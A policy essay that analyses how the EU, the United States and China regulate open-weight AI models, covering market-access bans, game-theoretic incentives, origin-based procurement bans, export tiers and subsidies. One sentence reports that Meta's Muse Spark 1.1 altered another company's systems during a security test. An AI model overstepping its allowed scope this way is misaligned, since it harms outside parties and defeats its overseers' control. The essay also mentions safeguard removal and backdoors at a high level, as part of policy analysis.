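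Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build, and thought those rules might also have a worldwide effect. The rules arrived, but there is little sign that they have changed published weights. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed that companies would comply rather than leave Europe because its market is large. That incentive is weaker for developers who give their models away, since they may lose little direct revenue by excluding Europeans.

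They also rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high. The Commission produced detailed guidelines and a code that most leading American developers signed, which supports their view that it can write rules, but its ability to enforce them is still in doubt.

The forecast was more accurate about other governments. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing special duties on developers of high-impact systems and very powerful models. SB 53, like the European code, relies on published frameworks and incident reports, although California had its own debate about frontier models and may not have copied the code. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow European rules, but China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's equivalent duty took effect. They also thought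 the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU, which has held true so far at the federal level.

### Market access through hosting companies

The United States could put more pressure on open-weight developers than the EU can, because it is home to Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposed requiring every model, open or closed and foreign or domestic, to meet American safety rules before its developer could offer it in the American market. The government would ban models that failed and enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies.

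The Trump administration's voluntary review of advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this exclusion makes no sense. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing the weights would not make the new model less likely to misbehave.

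One reason to test open models' safeguards is that many people use the models unmodified, and an AI agent can do damage by accident even if nobody has tampered with it. A common objection is that people can remove the safeguards within minutes, so there is little point in testing them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through further training or by training another model on the closed models' answers. This is a weaker reply because the comparison is uneven. A company that sells further training on its own servers can inspect the data and close the account.

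Another objection is that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says published weights "are shared globally in minutes". MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people evade those laws. Guns are a poor comparison because a smuggler needs another gun for each buyer, while one copy of a model can be duplicated for everyone. Illegal images spread more like weights do. Bans have not eliminated these images but have made them much harder to find on ordinary websites.

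MacCarthy and Peng are partly talking about different people. A bank won't build its customer service on an illegal model, and Amazon won't offer one to its customers. A developer might add safeguards to avoid losing that business, much as shipowners choose a better flag to avoid delays in port. A ban would therefore control commercial use fairly well, even if copies of the model remained available.

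Someone determined to misuse a model needs only one of those copies and the hardware to run it. For the largest models, the hardware is a real obstacle. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and would need eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece. Cloud companies could refuse to rent out such hardware for a banned model, but they often can't tell which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's data. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach foreign data centres and proposes cooperation with China to close the gap.

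Suppose that half of the 40 in harm from a model in the two-developer example comes from people who would use it unmodified and give up if it refused, and half from people who would remove the refusals. If the developer adds refusals as a condition of market access, they avert 20 of the harm. To avert more, the condition would have to require safeguards that are harder to remove, such as filtered training data, or keep the most dangerous models from being published.

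The government would also have to review a model before its developer published the weights, because a later ban would have the same limits as a European recall. A foreign developer would submit to that review only if it needed American business. Moonshot, which relies on other companies to run its models, has more to lose from an American ban than Alibaba, which has its own cloud and a large market at home.

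## Rivalry between the United States and China

China and the United States produce nearly all the strongest open-weight models. If both countries required safeguards, protections could improve as models became more capable. Neither does, and people in both countries argue that strict rules would only help the other side. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this warning as an example of how AI companies argue against regulation.

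### Why neither government wants to go first

The case against requiring safeguards alone rests on four claims:

- Safeguard rules slow a country's developers down or make their models less attractive.
- The other country won't adopt similar rules.
- The advantage that the other country gains will last.
- This advantage matters more to national security than the harm the rules would prevent.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes every claim except the one about what the other country will do.

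Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up companies' work by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. The comparison with cars is generous to this argument, because a driver saves fuel with a cleaner car, while someone using an open-weight model gains nothing when it refuses to help with a weapon. But some safeguards, such as the data filter in *Deep Ignorance*, need little extra computing.

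Abiri also doubts that any lead would last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Other estimates of the gap are much larger. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China was two years behind because it had only 5% of America's computing power. The gap looks small in hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

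A lead in open-weight models is even harder to keep, because a Chinese company can download an American model on the day it comes out. But a country can gain users by publishing weights. The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make foreign companies depend on Chinese models. If safeguards drove those companies to a rival's models, they might be slow to return. Abiri's evidence about shrinking leads doesn't apply to this version of the argument.

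Abiri argues that a country that drops its safety rules endangers its own national security. Weak rules help foreign governments spread disinformation now, may later put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and could eventually leave countries with AI systems that nobody controls. Each country's attempt to get ahead therefore leaves all of them more vulnerable, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

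That is a good reason for both countries to have rules, but a weaker reason for either to act alone on open weights, because someone who can't get help from an American model can download a Chinese one.

### What each government gains if the other acts

An invented example shows how much the effect of a country's safety rule depends on the other country. Suppose misuse of open-weight models does 30 units of harm in each country unless both require safeguards, because every misuser switches to models from the country that doesn't require them. Suppose also that if only one country has no rule, it takes users worth 10 units from the other. Each cell gives the American result, then the Chinese one.

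| | China requires safeguards | China doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **United States requires safeguards** | 0, 0 | −40, −20 |
| **United States doesn't** | −20, −40 | −30, −30 |

If China has no rule, the United States does better without one, at −30 instead of −40. But if China has a rule, the United States does better with one, because dropping it would gain 10 in users but bring back 30 in harm. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each government does best by matching the other, whereas the two developers each cut safeguards whatever the other did.

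More generally, let a be the value of the users a country gains by being the only one without a rule, h the harm it suffers unless both have one, and p the chance that the other country requires safeguards. A country does better to require them when

p > a/h

With the numbers above, each government has reason to act only if it thinks the other is at least slightly more than one-third likely to act. If the users were worth more than 30, neither would have reason to act even if it were certain the other would, and the governments would be in a prisoner's dilemma like the developers'.

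A government has more reason to cooperate than a developer does, because many of the victims of misuse live in its country. But officials may focus on how many people use a model and overlook the harm, especially if companies lobby them and the harm hasn't happened yet. A third country could also undermine cooperation between the United States and China by publishing an equally capable model without safeguards. Still, if some misusers give up when a model refuses, a country's rule does some good even if no other country adopts it.

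### What Washington has done

The Trump administration has concentrated on closed models. In June 2026 an executive order asked American companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before release, to see whether the models could exploit security flaws. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that Anthropic then released Fable, a reportedly safer version of Mythos, without the test, and that the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. The department lifted the ban after about three weeks of talks with the company.

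The department could not have done this to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has had no legal tool for controlling published weights since it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, and even that rule exempted them.

In August the White House settled on another voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which it doesn't plan to publish. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework covers closed models and that its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the government. He said that negotiations over access to Chinese models and government purchases of them were continuing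 separately.

Critics thought the exemption would help Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected it to give them a "boost". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that most of the best open models are Chinese, and thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

The exemption also affects American developers. A company that wants the government's goodwill has to let officials review a closed model before release, but can publish an open one without that delay. The review is voluntary, so the difference may be small, but it favours open releases, which nobody can correct afterwards.

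### Bans based on where a model comes from

Congress has paid more attention to open-weight models, mostly by trying to keep Chinese ones out of government. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a law that bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, the related company High Flyer or certain countries. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two wider proposals. An earlier proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would create a public list of AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries (The Washington Times, 2025).

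| Measure | Who couldn't use the models | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act** | The Pentagon | DeepSeek, High Flyer and systems from certain countries | Law |
| **No Adversarial AI Act** | Federal agencies | Systems on the public list | Proposed in June 2025 |
| **China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670)** | Federal agencies | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software that relies on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
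| **Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill** | The Pentagon | Models associated with developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models derived from them | Approved in committee |

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate calendar on 15 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text before section 1651 can become law.

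The proposals would apply to more than the computers of the Pentagon and other agencies. Under H.R. 10670, an American company that built its software on a restricted Chinese model couldn't sell that software to the government. Section 1651 covers any model substantially derived from a restricted one, including by further training or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Zhou thinks companies serving the government may rely less on Chinese models as a result.

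None of these measures seems to reward safeguards. Z.ai couldn't escape section 1651 by filtering its training data. An American company that made a Chinese model much harder to misuse would still have a derivative of a restricted model, while an American open-weight model that refused nothing would be outside the ban. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, a company can get off the list only by showing that it is free of the adversary's influence, however safe its models are.

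An American ban gives a developer a reason to add safeguards only if adding them would avoid the ban. In the two-developer example, a developer gains 15 by cutting safeguards. If it loses 20 to a ban whatever it does, it still gains 15 by cutting them. If it could avoid that loss by adding safeguards, it would add them. Similarly, European port inspectors ranked flags by their detention records, which gave Liberia a reason to improve its ships. Liberia would have had no such reason if the inspectors had turned away every Liberian ship.

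Customers have legitimate reasons to consider a model's origin. Senator Tom Cotton, who asked the administration in July 2026 to ban Chinese models for agencies and contractors, argued that they might contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret signal can trigger. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* quotes Cotton's warning that auditing gives only limited assurance. If tests can't find a backdoor, knowing who trained the model is useful to an agency with secrets to protect. But avoiding a model because of its origin protects the customer, not the people whom a criminal attacks with the same weights.

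The House report blurs this distinction. It warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars of computing, but open-weight models in general have this weakness, not just Chinese ones. It also describes break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, and an American procurement ban would not have prevented the break-ins.

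The administration has considered stronger measures. In 2025 it discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches, Axios reported. That would have given hosts a reason to prefer models that resist hijacking, and perhaps to pay for improvements. The Commerce Department also considered adding more Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with them. Hugging Face was able to run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers even though Z.ai is already on that list.

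### Why Beijing supports open weights

The Chinese government has reasons to want companies to publish weights beyond the companies' need for customers and publicity. Cheung and Wang trace several of them to China's shortage of computing power. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it without using Chinese chips. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the model, which matters because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

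Open weights also serve Beijing's idea of national security. Government offices, banks and the army can run a published model offline and train it on secret data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models adds little danger to China, because few people have the computing power to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger ones. That may be right about threats to China, but it doesn't account for harm to people in other countries.

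Influence abroad is another motive. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises developing countries better access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept their technical standards, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". This resembles the Brussels effect, except that the standards spread through the product rather than through conditions on market access. If Chinese developers built strong safeguards into their weights, the safeguards would spread in the same way.

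### What Chinese rules cover

China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and prevent illegal content, including calls to overthrow the state. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a test set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Few governments have set a numerical target for refusals, let alone a limit on unnecessary ones.

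A company that only uploads weights to a foreign website isn't offering such a service, so the rules don't cover the releases that pose the greatest danger to foreigners. But most Chinese developers also run a chatbot at home using much the same model, which may be why some political restrictions end up in the weights that people download abroad. The restrictions are weaker abroad, however. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far more of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English, so developers can partly separate the two markets even within one set of weights.

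Webster notes that Chinese rules already address several stages of a model's development, from training data to the finished service. Officials could therefore extend them to biological or cyber misuse without creating a new system.

### Proposals to limit Chinese releases

In the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry discussed export limits on advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. FDD, citing Reuters, reports that the ideas covered both closed and open models, with simple licences for weaker ones and much tighter controls on the strongest. The ministry also wanted harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* noted at the time that officials had not made any decisions or published any regulations.

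Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, had proposed three tiers of control in May, at a discussion that China's highest court convened:

| Technology | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| **Basic and general-purpose** | File with the regulator |
| **Strategic and frontier** | Pass a security assessment and comply with export controls |
| **Core to national security** | Keep it closed, or open it only within strict limits |

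Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. Read literally, this proposal would have barred Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which the company trained to find such flaws.

Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on tiers. Part of their evidence is that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the idea to the public in July. But the tiers could serve different purposes. A security assessment might require a developer to show that its safeguards survive tampering, which would reward better protection. Or it might test only whether foreign rivals could learn something valuable from the weights. In that case, a company could publish a model with no safeguards, as long as the weights revealed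 nothing valuable to those rivals.

Keeping the most capable Chinese models closed would help third parties, even if Beijing did it for other reasons, because misusers would have to wait until someone else published a comparable model. The best American open-weight model still trails the best Chinese one, so Beijing currently has more influence than Washington over how capable a model misusers can get.

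Webster doubts that Beijing has settled its position on open-weight models. Many listeners took Xi Jinping's July call for "open source and openness" as an endorsement of open weights, but Webster points out that Xi's next point was about risk and control, and that the Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security. The government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and didn't, which suggests that it found their risks acceptable. It doesn't show that the government would accept the risks of every future model.

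Webster thinks a political threat to the party is an unlikely reason for a crackdown, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely. A cyberattack on important Chinese systems, or a catastrophe abroad that people blame on a Chinese model, is a more plausible reason. A demonstration that a model can help make a dangerous pathogen could also change officials' minds. Even then, they might require filtered training data or better refusals instead of banning publication.

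Chinese officials may also be counting on American companies to run into new dangers first, giving China time to react. That approach was safer when Chinese models were further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, only about two months after the closed model it matched, so China might now have little time to write and enforce a rule after a warning from the United States. The release also supports Webster's view that Beijing is undecided, since Moonshot could still publish its best weights months after the Commerce Ministry's meetings.

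### Paying for safer models

If the US government can't stop Chinese releases, it could try to replace them with safer American ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety. Under this arrangement, which economists call an advance market commitment, the government pays only when a developer delivers, and it takes no share in the company. Hedlin also proposes that agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise or host a model themselves, and that closed labs be encouraged to sell open-weight developers the right to train on the closed models' answers.

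The main commercial problem with safeguards that protect third parties is that no customer wants to pay for them, and the proposal addresses this. In the two-developer example, a developer paid more than 15 to add safeguards would benefit from adding them even if its rival had none. Existing American support doesn't clearly depend on safeguards. A bill introduced on 27 August 2026 would have the Commerce Department support the "adoption and use" of American open models; PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as still in committee. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would also publicise the risks of Chinese models. Private investors, too, have reasons to fund openness without safety. Zhou reports that NVIDIA has put about $800 million into Reflection AI. NVIDIA gains when more people run open models on its chips.

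Hedlin argues that better American models would make the whole world safer because the United States could spread new safeguards through its releases and share the methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. A bank that switches from a Chinese model to a safer American one benefits, but someone planning an attack can still download the Chinese one. Subsidies can protect third parties from people determined to misuse a model only if Chinese developers also adopt the methods and the methods withstand tampering better than today's filters do.

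Paying for performance could also lower safety standards, if a subsidised American model became the first open-weight model able to do something dangerous and its safeguards failed. The government could reduce this risk by testing copies of each model after experts had tried to remove the safeguards, and by refusing to pay for a dangerous ability that no open-weight model already has.

The case for restricting release starts from the same weakness. If no built-in safeguard can survive a competent attacker, the only protection is to keep the weights private. Huang's negative list follows this reasoning, and Hedlin reports that some AI safety experts expect a ban on open-weight models. Hedlin replies that an American ban would leave the world to Chinese models. This objection is strong as long as the best open models are Chinese, because an American ban would then remove few of the models a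 serious attacker would choose. It is much weaker against a ban that both countries adopt, or against an American restriction on the first model to reach a dangerous new level.

A government could combine the two policies by paying for strong safeguards on models whose abilities are already widely available and restricting the few models with abilities beyond those.

### What the talks have produced

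Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States said it was open to discussing the two countries' "shared risks" from AI, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. At the summit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

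On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But when the presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

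The US and Chinese governments don't appear to have announced any commitment on open weights. The incident channel may help little with open-weight models, because the governments may not know which downloaded model a criminal used.

Exchanging testing methods is more promising. An agreement on built-in safeguards would be unusually easy to check, since each government could download the other country's models and test them without sending inspectors. If both used the same tests, including on copies with the refusals removed, each would soon know whether the other's developers were meeting a common standard. That could give governments some of the confidence they need in an assurance game. Testing released models wouldn't reveal a dangerous one before its release, so the governments would also have to share some results in advance.

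Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had leading open-weight models, because each would be giving up something comparable. Otherwise, Beijing could see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Banning Chinese models regardless of how well protected they are would make that suspicion harder to dispel.
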